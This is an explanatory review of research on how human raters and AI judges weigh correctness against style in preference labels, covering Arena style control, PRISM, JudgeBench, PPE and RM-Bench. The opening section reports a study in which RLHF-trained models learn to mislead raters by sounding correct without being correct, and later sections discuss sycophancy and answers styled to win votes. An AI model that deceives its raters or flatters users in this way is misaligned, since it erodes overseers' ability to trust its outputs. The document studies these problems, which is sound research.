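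Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the explanation in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code cut the reading passages so short that, in 86–88% of examples, the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward models were not given the passage. This left the model little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. They repeated the version based on Arena votes with the full passages, a newer model and instructions to reason first, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not rerun the programming task, where the cuts were milder. Wen and colleagues reply, in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many developers have to cut long texts, and that a reward model without the passage represents a person who has no time to read it.

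The critique is persuasive about training. RLHF with adequate information may well not produce this result, and Wen and colleagues had presented their set-up as standard practice. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and their objection does not refute its evidence that raters make errors. Even before RLHF, people with the passage in front of them and money at stake accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers to reading questions.

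### More time and more help

In fairness to the raters, three minutes is too short to read the passages. They average about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or somewhat under 4,000 words, which takes an ordinary reader around a quarter of an hour. Raters therefore have to rely on the model's argument. People can answer these questions when they have time, since three to five people per question produced the reading task's answer key without a time limit. The study measures how people do when they have to hurry. The same applies to the comparison with Arena, where Wen and colleagues suggest users may spend only about a minute. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges who could question the model and had no such time limit chose the wrong answer in 22% of cases when a single model argued for one option.

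People are also mostly right about short, plain claims. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test built around common misconceptions, one person followed written instructions to choose the true answer from each of 100 pairs of reference answers. The choices differed from the researchers' labels on 7 questions, some of which may have been worded ambiguously. This is limited evidence because it comes from only one person.

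Hosking and colleagues recommend using trained and well-motivated annotators, or several annotators per answer. Training and pay will not be enough on their own, since Wen and colleagues' raters still made mistakes after practising on warm-up examples and being paid more for correct judgements. Access to the correct answer may not be enough either. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) examined political statements that crowdworkers had often misjudged. In 13 cases, workers rated a statement as truer or falser than it was, often because of how plausible it sounded. In most of these cases, they had found the right verdict on a fact-checking site but followed their own opinion. People are more likely to do this with political claims than with questions about cycling.

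Human reviewers miss many errors in hard code, even with 50 minutes and the right tools. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and had other contractors review it. The reviewers caught far fewer of the bugs than ChatGPT did. CriticGPT, a model related to GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to write critiques, caught the most. McAleese and colleagues give three reasons for the contractors' results, in order of importance: they wrote shorter reviews, they did not know some of the software libraries, and some bugs were hard to find. Better instructions could fix only the first. The inserted bugs were harder to spot than the model's natural errors, so contractors should miss a smaller share of the errors in ordinary code.

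Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more complete reviews than contractors without it. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than those of contractors working alone.

The same method found errors in labels that OpenAI had already collected. McAleese and colleagues ran a critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly non-code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. Part of this difference probably comes from selection, since only answers with a reported problem were reviewed with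 a critique, and a critique can also lead a rater to see a fault that isn't there. Still, two contractors who agree that an answer is flawless may both have missed the same error, so high agreement between raters is weak evidence that they are right.

McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new, consistent ones. Raters who rely on a critic to label a validation set will tend to miss what the critic misses, and a judge built on a similar model may share those mistakes, much as it can share the mistakes in an answer key.

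All the models in these experiments are weak by late-2026 standards. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may well be harder to see, and human studies are expensive to repeat for each generation. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) examines how easily a rater can verify errors in answers to mathematical and factual questions. It uses three language models as raters, on the grounds that collecting human judgments at scale is infeasible. The results therefore show only how well those three models spot errors, and people may do better or worse.

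## How much of a preference label reflects correctness, and how much style?

A single vote does not show why the voter preferred an answer, but with thousands of votes, researchers can estimate which features of an answer are associated with winning. They use regression, which predicts an outcome (here a vote or a rating) from several features and estimates how much the outcome changes with each one when the others stay the same. The studies differ mainly in where the features come from. Some researchers count words and headings, some have people or language models score qualities such as correctness, and some use a program to find features that nobody chose in advance.

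### A rating model with a term for style

Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking by giving each model a strength, q, and predicting each vote from the difference between two strengths. This is called the Bradley-Terry model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the research group behind the site added style to the prediction. With a single style feature, the formula is:

P(A beats B) = s(q_A − q_B + g(style_A − style_B))

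Here s is the logistic function, s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. If the two models are equally strong and their answers have the same style, x is 0 and each answer has a 50% chance of winning the vote. The coefficient g is the weight of style. The regression estimates g and all the strengths together by finding the values that make the actual votes most likely.

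LMSYS used four style features: the length of the answer and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values. A gap of 20 tokens thus scores 0.02 on length when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20. LMSYS then rescaled the features so that it could compare their coefficients.

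Length had a coefficient of 0.249, much larger than those for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold (0.019). One more unit of a feature multiplies the odds of winning by e raised to that feature's coefficient, which for length is e^0.249, or about 1.28. Assuming that a unit is one standard deviation, the usual choice, a model with a one-unit length advantage wins 56% of votes against an equally strong model instead of 50%. A one-unit advantage in all four features would raise this to 58%. If a model would normally win 75% of votes against some opponent, a one-unit length advantage for the opponent lowers this to 70%.

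These effects are modest on a single vote, but they add up in a ranking because some models write long, heavily formatted answers to almost everything and many models are close in strength. When the ranking formula accounted for style, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

LMSYS calls what is left after this adjustment "substance", but q covers everything the four features leave out, including tone and willingness to answer. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, to the style features, so part of what had counted as substance became style. Each model also has a single q for all its answers, right or wrong, so style control cannot show how often voters pick the correct answer.

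The coefficients also depend on what else is in the formula. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists was 0.111 instead of 0.031. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so without a term for length, the coefficient for lists includes some of length's effect. The coefficient for length may include some of the effect of correctness in the same way. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and better. Arena, as the site is now called, gives a similar warning about sentiment, since positive answers may also be better.

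### Scoring correctness directly

Adding correctness to the regression requires someone to score it. In *HelpSteer* (2023), a data set from the chip company Nvidia, people scored answers for helpfulness and four other attributes: correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Helpfulness correlated strongly with correctness (0.85) and coherence (above 0.6), but only weakly with complexity and verbosity. In a regression of helpfulness on all four, each made a statistically significant contribution.

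Squaring the correlation between two scores gives the share of variation in one that the other accounts for, so correctness alone would account for about 73% of the variation in helpfulness. But HelpSteer's correctness scores are also human judgements. If the annotators' general impression of an answer influenced their marks for accuracy, as Hosking and colleagues suspected of their own raters, some of the 73% reflects how much they liked the answer. The figure also comes from helpfulness ratings, and people may weigh correctness differently when they choose between two answers.

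*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) examines the reasons annotators wrote for their choices. A language model sorted these reasons using 24 factors from Sharma and colleagues' 2023 study of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Factors close to HelpSteer's own attributes came up in 90.1% of cases, stylistic factors such as friendliness and politeness in 5.9%, and sycophantic factors in 1.4%. Earlier work, including Sharma and colleagues' study, had found that stylistic and sycophantic factors substantially influence human judgments. *HelpSteer2-Preference* attributes the difference to its guidance, which told annotators to focus on substance.

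These percentages are weak evidence that the guidance worked, though it may well have. Verbosity and complexity are among HelpSteer's own attributes, so an annotator could mention length without adding to the 5.9%. People told to judge substance will also tend to give substantive reasons, regardless of what drew them to the answer.

### What people say they want and what they reward

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares people's stated priorities with their ratings, using the PRISM data set from late 2023. In PRISM, 1,396 people first scored the importance of several attributes from 0 to 100. Factuality averaged 88.7, just behind helpfulness at 89.6. The participants then put their own questions to up to four models at a time and rated each answer from 1 to 100.

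Chen and colleagues computed twelve features for each of 29,347 answers. Seven stood in for attributes in the survey, and the other five, including length and formatting, covered things the survey had not asked about. The regression compared only answers to the same prompt and controlled for the model that wrote each answer and its position on the screen. Length had the largest effect, with an answer one standard deviation longer getting 5.56 more points. Similarity to the prompt, the stand-in for helpfulness, added 3.69 points, and lists and headings added 1.93. Phrases typical of refusals subtracted 2.14.

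PRISM has no real measure of factuality, so it does not show that participants said they wanted facts and then rewarded length. Its stand-in, the number of numerals and capitalised words per 100 words, had almost no relation to how factual participants found the answer they had chosen (a standardised coefficient of 0.01). Length predicted this better (0.09). Half of the answers were no longer than 57 words, and at that length a longer answer may contain more information or may just look more informative. PRISM cannot separate the two because nobody checked the facts.

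### Letting a program find the features

A regression can find an effect only for features that somebody thought to include. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for features. The researchers converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild these differences from a few components. It learned 32 features per data set, of which about four were active in a typical pair. A language model read pairs with high values of a feature and described what set the two answers apart, for example "uses emojis". Another model applied the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers kept the feature only if that model's judgments matched the feature's values better than chance. They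 then used a regression, with length held constant, to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning.

In Arena votes, headings, lists and bold type raised a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. In Community Alignment, a collection of choices by annotators in five countries, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the chance of winning by 48 points. Other preferences reversed between data sets. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and Arena but hurt in HH-RLHF, a set of crowdworkers' choices from Anthropic.

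Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those on mathematics and coding, because they expected correctness to dominate voters' choices on them and doubted that embeddings would capture it. Their results therefore do not compare style with correctness, and the large formatting effects apply to questions where a voter has fewer errors to find.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured correctness alongside style in *Feedback Forensics*. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label which answer in a pair showed more of a given trait, and compared those labels with the human votes. Each trait's "strength" is Cohen's κ between the labels and the votes, multiplied by the share of pairs in which one answer showed more of the trait. On 10,000 Arena conversations from mid-2024, the strengths were 0.17 for structured formatting, 0.16 for verbosity,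 0.11 for factual correctness and 0.10 for confident statements.

Formatting has a higher strength than correctness, but this does not mean that voters care more about it. Strength also depends on how often the answers differ in each trait. Suppose two answers differ in correctness in 20% of pairs, and κ on those pairs is 0.55. The strength is 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11. If they differ in formatting in 85% of pairs and κ is 0.2, the strength is 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17, even though voters follow correctness far more closely when the answers differ in it. The correctness marks are also a language model's judgments, made without an answer key. Findeis and colleagues measured each trait separately, so a vote for an answer that is both correct and well formatted counts towards both.

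### Agreeing with the user

Some features, such as agreement with the user, can't be assigned to style or correctness without looking at the question. If a student writes that the slower leg of a ride counts for more in the average speed, a good answer agrees with her. But if she writes that the average speed for legs at 30 and 20 must be 25, agreeing with her is an error.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated such cases in three preference data sets. A language model classified each user claim as valid, invalid, contested or of some other kind, and rated the response on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It matched the human majority on whether agreement was inappropriate in 92% of 299 test examples. The researchers then took the share of pairs in which the more agreeable answer was preferred and subtracted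 the share in which the less agreeable one was.

| Users' claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

(Differences in percentage points.)

The preferred and rejected answers were equally agreeable in 40% of pairs in HH-RLHF, 52% in Arena and 70% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate, which is evidence against the idea that human feedback broadly teaches models to flatter. A regression that treated all agreement as sycophancy would count many votes for correct answers as votes for flattery.

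Their conclusion fits the Arena votes less well. The largest Arena margin in the table is for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where a good answer would push back. Arena visitors judge replies to their own messages, so they may be defending their own side of a quarrel. Community Alignment's annotators took part in a study designed to collect diverse values, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that this framing changes which answer people choose.

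### Why there is no single percentage

Even if researchers could measure correctness and style perfectly, the share of each in a set of preference labels would depend on the pairs. To see why, let C be 1 if only answer A is correct, −1 if only B is, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. Let S be A's advantage in style, scaled to have a variance of 1. The number that goes into the logistic function, which is the logarithm of the odds, is then:

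x = bC + gS

The coefficients b and g describe how strongly the raters respond to correctness and to style. If the order of the answers is random, C and S both average zero. C² equals 1 on pairs that differ in correctness and 0 on the rest, so the variance of C is simply d, the share of pairs that differ. The two parts of x therefore have variances of b²d and g². If C and S are uncorrelated, the share due to correctness is:

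b²d / (b²d + g²)

If b = 1.1, a correct answer beats an incorrect one 75% of the time when their styles are equal. If g = 0.5, an answer with one standard deviation more style wins 62% of votes against an equally correct one. With these values, correctness accounts for 33% of the variation in x when 10% of the pairs differ in correctness and 74% when 60% differ, even though the raters respond to errors and style in the same way in both cases.

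The shares of correctness and style are harder to separate when the two are correlated. Suppose that 60% of the pairs differ in correctness and that C and S have a correlation of 0.3, because the correct answers also tend to be longer and better laid out. The variance of x then includes a third term that belongs to both. With the same b and g, correctness accounts for 59% of the variance, style for 20% and the shared term for 21%. More data would not determine how to divide that 21% between correctness and style.

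The PRISM regression is an example of this. Chen and colleagues explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation using only the model and the position on the screen, and 25.6% after adding all twelve features. The five features that the survey had not asked about account for 59% of the additional 6.1 points if they enter the regression before the seven stand-ins, but 49% if they enter after them. The full regression leaves about three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Some of that is presumably correctness, which no feature measured, and some is noise.

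The preferences a data set shows also depend on where its answers came from. PRISM collected answers from 21 models, which differ in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, researchers asked one model for four answers with diverse values, so its pairs differ more in content. Movva and colleagues point out that a data set can show a preference for a feature only if its paired answers differ in that feature. In later turns of the PRISM conversations, people compared two answers from the same model, and the effect of length fell from 5.56 points to 1.84.

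Raters also differ in how much weight they give to style. In MultiPref, two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo each judged the same 10,000 pairs, so the pairs cannot explain differences between raters. Findeis and colleagues found that verbosity had a strength of 0.30 and 0.32 in two samples of expert choices, 0.37 in both samples of non-expert choices and 0.38 in GPT-4-Turbo's choices. Formatting followed the same order. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and the language model may rely on simpler rules of thumb. The differences are not large, but a developer who replaces expert labels with a model's verdicts should expect somewhat more weight on length and layout.

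The formula for x also assumes that each feature has the same effect everywhere, and it often doesn't. Refusing is usually good when the request is for a weapon and bad when it is for a recipe. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF with and without four extra inputs: length, signs of refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt. Adding these inputs raised the best score from below 0.74 to 0.84, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Each input had only a weak effect alone, and much of the influence came from combinations. When features work in combination, adding up a separate share for each one doesn't make sense.

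### One wrong answer, or two right ones

Suppose two voters compare answers to the cycling question. One prefers A, which is well presented but wrong, to B, which is terse but correct. The other prefers C, which is correct and includes an explanation, to B. Both chose the longer answer, so in a regression without a term for correctness, both votes raise the coefficient for length, even though the first voter chose a wrong answer and the second chose a better explanation.

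When both answers are right, a preference between them must reflect something other than correctness, such as clarity, depth, tone or chance. Preferring the better layout does no harm to accuracy in these pairs, but it can lead a rater to choose the wrong answer when only one is right. An average over both kinds of pair doesn't accurately describe either, so researchers who want to know how often style overrides correctness need correctness labels for the answers and a separate estimate for pairs in which only one is right.

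Style must also vary independently of correctness within those pairs. If the right answers in a validation set are usually the longer ones, a judge that always picks the longer answer will have high pairwise accuracy even if it can't find errors. RM-Bench, a test for reward models, avoids this problem by presenting right and wrong answers in several styles.

The most direct way to compare the influence of correctness and style is to control the flaws in the answers being judged. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji had a model write deliberately flawed answers and asked crowdworkers, experts and language models to judge them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Because the researchers planted the flaws, this is better evidence that style can outweigh correctness than any correlation in Arena votes.

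The experiment doesn't establish how much correctness matters relative to length in general, though. A wrong date in a long biography is a small fault, while a one-line biography may be useless to the reader who asked for it. The ranking might have been different if the factual errors had been more serious or the short answers longer. An experiment with planted flaws also can't show how often the pairs in a real data set resemble the ones it tested.

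### When is style a bias?

Most people who ask for help want more from an answer than correctness, so not every effect of style on a preference label is a bias. A patient needs to understand an explanation of her diagnosis, and a numbered list can keep someone from skipping a step in a repair. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that when some users want a concise definition and others a detailed explanation with examples, neither group is mistaken about quality. A beginner may need background that an expert finds tedious.

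The PRISM data support part of this argument. About 24% of the participants asked for longer or more detailed answers in at least one of their comments, and 7% asked for shorter ones. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in their later ratings. For these people, at least, the response to length matches a preference they had stated. Averages also hide differences in taste. Bullet points did far better than paragraphs in Community Alignment, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of its annotators preferred paragraphs.

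Style is most clearly a bias when it changes what a rater believes about the facts. The confident tone in Hosking and colleagues' experiment did this by making crowdworkers overlook errors. A useful test is whether the rater would still choose the same answer after learning which one is right. A student who learns that 25 km/h is wrong will probably drop answer A, however much she liked its layout, so its style misled her. She would have no reason to drop C. A preference for length can pass this test for one pair of answers and fail it for another, and a regression coefficient for length combines both cases.

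Developers also have an incentive to add style that doesn't help the user, because that is easier than making a model more accurate. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick while an experimental version of the model was on Chatbot Arena. Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions on the same prompts and found that the Arena version was more verbose, more enthusiastic and more heavily formatted in nearly every pair. Their comparison doesn't show how many votes the added style won, but people who downloaded the public model got something noticeably different from what Arena visitors had voted on.

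Movva and colleagues found that Arena visitors often voted against answers that had correctly refused a toxic request. This is a real preference, but it has little to do with either factual accuracy or presentation. When the researchers reversed the labels on up to 1,000 such pairs and trained a reward model on the result, its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere. Because they changed only these pairs, they didn't have to decide how to treat formatting or length.

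Style control is much less precise. It removes whatever correlates with length from a model's rating, including the explanation that makes C better than B. If one model usually writes answers like C and another usually writes answers like B, the adjustment will narrow the gap between their ratings, even if every extra sentence was worth reading.

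## Do judges that agree with people also pick the correct answer?

A judge that rarely finds mistakes can still agree with most human votes if it shares the voters' taste in layout and length. Suppose people have voted on 100 pairs of answers. In 30 pairs, one answer is right and the other is wrong, and the voters chose the right one in 21 of them. In the other 70, both answers are right or both are wrong.

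One judge chooses by style alone. It agrees with the voters on 15 of the 30 pairs where only one answer is correct and on 56 of the other 70, or 71% overall. A second judge always picks the correct answer in those 30 pairs and guesses on the other 70. It agrees with the voters on 21 of the 30 and about 35 of the 70, or about 56% overall. A developer who picks the judge with the higher agreement will therefore pick the one that ignores correctness.

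A judge that always finds the correct answer and also shares the voters' taste would agree with them on 21 + 56 pairs, or 77%, only six points more than the judge that goes by style. To see why, let d be the share of pairs whose answers differ in correctness, r the voters' accuracy on those pairs and a the judge's. If the judge and the voters make their mistakes independently, the earlier formula for label errors applies to these pairs with e = 1 − r, so each extra point of a adds d(2r − 1) points to overall agreement. With d = 0.3 and r = 0.7, that is 0.12 points, so raising the judge's accuracy on these pairs from 50% to 100% adds only six points.

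Agreement is even less informative when the judge's mistakes aren't independent of the voters' mistakes. The style judge agreed with the voters on 15 of the 30 pairs. It picked the right answer 24 times if it avoided all nine of the voters' mistakes, but only 6 times if it repeated them all. We need correctness labels to tell these cases apart.

### How JudgeBench works

Tan and colleagues, who hold that correctness should outrank style, built JudgeBench to test judges against such labels. Their procedure has five steps:

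1. Collect hard questions that a program can check. Theirs are college-level exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming contests.
2. Have one strong model, GPT-4o, answer each question several times.
3. Check the answers, and discard any question on which all of them were right or all were wrong.
4. Pair a right answer with a wrong answer to the same question.
5. Show the judge each pair twice, in both orders. It succeeds if it picks the right answer both times, or once with a tie the other time.

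The idea behind the third step is that a model that solves a question only some of the time will also struggle to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Having a single model, GPT-4o, write the answers also keeps their style similar and means that GPT-4o is the only judge that can favour its own writing.

The resulting set has 350 pairs. GPT-4o scored 50.9% when prompted only for a verdict, and 56.6% when prompted to write its own answer first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, did much better. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75.4%, and in early 2025 o3-mini scored 80.9% at its highest reasoning effort and 70.6% at its lowest. With 350 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about four or five points either way, so the gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini is real, but many smaller gaps in the table may be due to chance.

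Both answers in a JudgeBench pair come from the same model, so a low score is poor evidence that style misled the judge. More likely, the judge couldn't find the error.

### What a guessing judge would score

Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's 50.9% as no better than random guessing, and most specially trained judges as well below random. Both descriptions assume that a guesser scores 50%. But under the JudgeBench rule, a judge that flips a new coin for each order of the two answers scores 25% on average, because it has to pick the right answer both times (½ × ½). It contradicts itself on half of the pairs, and each contradiction counts as an error. A guesser scores 50% only if it flips one coin per pair and uses the result for both orders.

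GPT-4o's score is therefore about twice what a judge would get by flipping a coin for each verdict. Of the eight specially trained judges that scored below 50%, only PandaLM scored below 25%, at 13%. Even that score doesn't show that PandaLM favors wrong answers, since a judge that always picks the first answer, or always declares a tie, scores zero.

Averaging the judge's accuracy over the two orders gives a fairer comparison. If a judge never declares ties, this average is its JudgeBench score plus half the share of pairs on which its choice changes with the order. Any judge that guesses then gets 50%, including one that always picks the first answer.

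The difference matters most when JudgeBench compares judges with reward models. A reward model scores each answer once, so the order of the answers has no effect and guessing gives 50%. Skywork's reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.3%, while Llama-3.1-8B as an ordinary judge scored 40.9%. Tan and colleagues conclude that a developer can turn a weak model into a good specialised checker. That may be true, but if the ordinary judge gave contradictory verdicts on 40% of the pairs, its average accuracy would be about 61%, almost the same as the reward model's.

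Small models do contradict themselves that often. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) swapped the order of the two answers in 1,120 pairs and found that Llama-3-8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76% of them, Qwen3-4B on 44% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25%. Those pairs are not from JudgeBench, so the rates on JudgeBench could differ.

The strict rule still makes sense for someone who needs to rely on single verdicts, because a judge whose verdict changes with the order of the answers hasn't really picked one. But a ranking shouldn't combine scores under this rule with scores for a method that can't give contradictory verdicts.

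### The same judges on votes and on correctness

PPE, a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, allows a more direct comparison because it tests many of the same judges on both kinds of label. Its preference half uses Arena votes by 6,120 people on answers from 20 popular models, and its accuracy scores exclude ties. In the correctness half, a single model wrote all 32 answers to each prompt. The prompts cover general knowledge, science, mathematics, short programs and instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right. From each remaining prompt they drew five pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. Judges saw each pair once, in random order, so guessing gives 50% for both judges and reward models.

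| Judge or reward model | Agrees with the vote | Picks the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Arena-Hard instructions | 67.3% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AlpacaEval instructions | 65.3% | 59% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Arena-Hard instructions | 66.5% | 63% |
| GPT-4o-mini, AlpacaEval instructions | 62.8% | 56% |
| Preference for the longer answer | 59.8% | 46% |
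| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% |

Judges that agree with people more often also tend to pick the correct answer more often, but the correlation between the two accuracies is only about 0.5 across the 15 judges and reward models with results on both halves, leaving out the length rule. OffsetBias, a reward model trained on data meant to remove biases, agreed with voters slightly less often than the length rule did. On correctness, it beat the length rule by 18 points and came third overall. Someone choosing a reward model by its agreement with votes would have passed it over.

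The length rule is the closest real counterpart to the style judge in the 100-pair example. It matches almost 60% of human votes without reading the answers, but it picks the correct answer slightly less often than guessing would. On the programming problems it is right only 31% of the time, evidently because the wrong programs in this set are often the longer ones.

The judges share some of this preference for longer answers. On pairs where people had voted for the shorter answer, GPT-4o's agreement fell from 67.7% to 52.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.3% to 52.3%. Bias towards length could explain the drop, but so could careless voting. If longer answers are usually better, a larger share of the votes for shorter ones are careless, and a good judge would disagree with those too.

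A judge's instructions affect its correctness more than its agreement with human votes. Under the Arena-Hard instructions, a judge writes its own answer before it compares the two it is given. Switching to these from the AlpacaEval instructions raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's agreement with votes by two points and its correctness by nine. Llama-3.1-70B's agreement fell by one point, while its correctness rose by four. A developer who tuned a judge's instructions on votes alone could easily miss most of the benefit, or discard instructions that improve correctness.

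Claude's 67% on human preference is a better result than its 68% on correctness. When Chiang and colleagues had experts relabel Arena votes, the experts agreed with visitors only 73–83% of the time, even though those pairs compared a strong model with weaker ones. PPE's pairs are probably closer in quality, so 67% may not be far below what a careful person would achieve. On correctness, a perfect judge would score close to 100%, apart from label errors, and 68% is less than halfway from chance to that score.

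### Varying style and correctness separately

JudgeBench keeps style roughly constant and PPE doesn't control it, so neither directly tests what a judge does when the wrong answer looks better. RM-Bench tests this by varying correctness and style independently.

A simplified version has one right and one wrong answer, each written in a plain style and a polished style. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives four pairs. A judge that simply prefers polished answers is correct when only the right answer is polished, incorrect when only the wrong one is, and guesses on the two pairs with matching styles. Its average accuracy is 50%, however strongly style correlates with correctness in ordinary data.

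The average can still hide a serious weakness. A judge that scored 100% with style in its favour, 75% on each pairing with matched styles and 20% with style against it would average 67.5%. A judge that scored 67.5% on every pairing would have the same average, and only the breakdown by style would show the difference. In the results that *Skywork-Reward-V2* collects, GPT-4o averages 73.1% on RM-Bench and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74.5%, so both clearly respond to correctness, but these averages don't show how often they pick a wrong answer that has the better style.

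Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, studied this question by deliberately damaging answers. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 questions on which a judge compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. They took the answers of the top-scoring model in their sample and made altered versions of the full set, each with one kind of change. They changed one important fact in each answer themselves, for example by replacing "always" with "never". GPT-4o-mini made the other kinds of changes and was told not to change the facts.

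| Change to every answer | Fall in the model's score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The judge, also GPT-4o-mini, penalized sarcasm far more than factual error. This is good evidence that a judge can penalize a serious factual mistake only slightly. It is weaker evidence about how the judge weighs facts against tone, because the sarcasm affected every sentence and the false claim only one, and because extreme compression probably removes useful content along with the padding. The experiment also doesn't show whether the judge missed the error or noticed it and gave it little weight.

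In a separate test, Feuer and colleagues asked judges for an overall verdict and for verdicts on five criteria. Across the models being judged, the style score had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, averaged over four judges. The correlation was 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. Feuer and colleagues infer that judges put style first and nearly ignore some of the criteria. But each judge gave all six scores itself. If it formed a general impression and then scored the criteria to match, style may have been closest to the overall score because it is the vaguest criterion. The correlation for correctness is also high, but it doesn't show that the judges were right about which answers were correct, because nobody checked those scores against an answer key.

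Feuer and colleagues also compared how different benchmarks rank eight leading models. Arena-Hard-Auto had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, but only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. This fits the PPE results, but the correlations are imprecise because they are based on only eight models. A correlation of 0.51, for example, is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9.

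### When the judge cannot solve the problem

The simplest explanation for a judge missing an error is that it can't answer the question itself. Tan and colleagues had four models solve the JudgeBench questions directly and compared the results with the models' scores as judges.

| Model | Mathematics: solving, judging | Programming: solving, judging | All questions: solving, judging |
|---|---|---|---|
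| GPT-4o | 58.9%, 75.0% | 73.8%, 59.5% | 54.6%, 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7%, 66.1% | 88.1%, 64.3% | 64.6%, 64.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 63.3%, 69.6% | 66.7%, 50.0% | 57.7%, 56.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5%, 64.3% | 64.3%, 26.2% | 40.3%, 47.1% |

Overall, each model judges about as well as it solves, except Gemini, which judges somewhat better than it solves. Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are closely linked, and that errors are easier to spot in mathematics than in code. The figures for each subject are rough because there are only 56 mathematics pairs and 42 programming pairs, but all four models show the same difference between the two subjects.

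Judging is easier than solving, so equal percentages don't mean equal ability. GPT-4o solves 54.6% of the questions. If it judged all of those correctly and flipped a new coin for each judgment on the rest, it would score 54.6 + 45.4/4, or about 66%. It scored 56.6%. One possible explanation is that the judge works out its own answer and picks the response that matches it. When its own answer is wrong, it may well match the wrong response, particularly if the same model wrote that response, so the judge would do worse than guessing on the questions it can't solve.

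A judge can also fail on questions it can solve. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on PPE questions both as solvers and as judges. Better solvers were better judges on average, but the models still misjudged between 14% and 37% of the problems they had solved correctly. Some of this gap comes from luck, because a model can guess the right option on a multiple-choice question and then have no basis for judging someone else's answer. Consistent with this, the gap for Qwen2.5-7B was larger on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions (45%), than on competition mathematics (34%). But luck can't explain much of the 34%, since people and models rarely guess the right answer to a competition problem.

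Sun and colleagues then put the correct answer in the judge's instructions, and all the models converged on about 95% accuracy. This suggests that when judges fail on checkable questions, it is mostly because they miss the error rather than because they knowingly prefer a well-presented wrong answer. If style often outweighed known errors, providing the correct answer would have helped much less. But providing it may also lead judges to focus on correctness, so judges without it could still give style more weight than the 95% implies.

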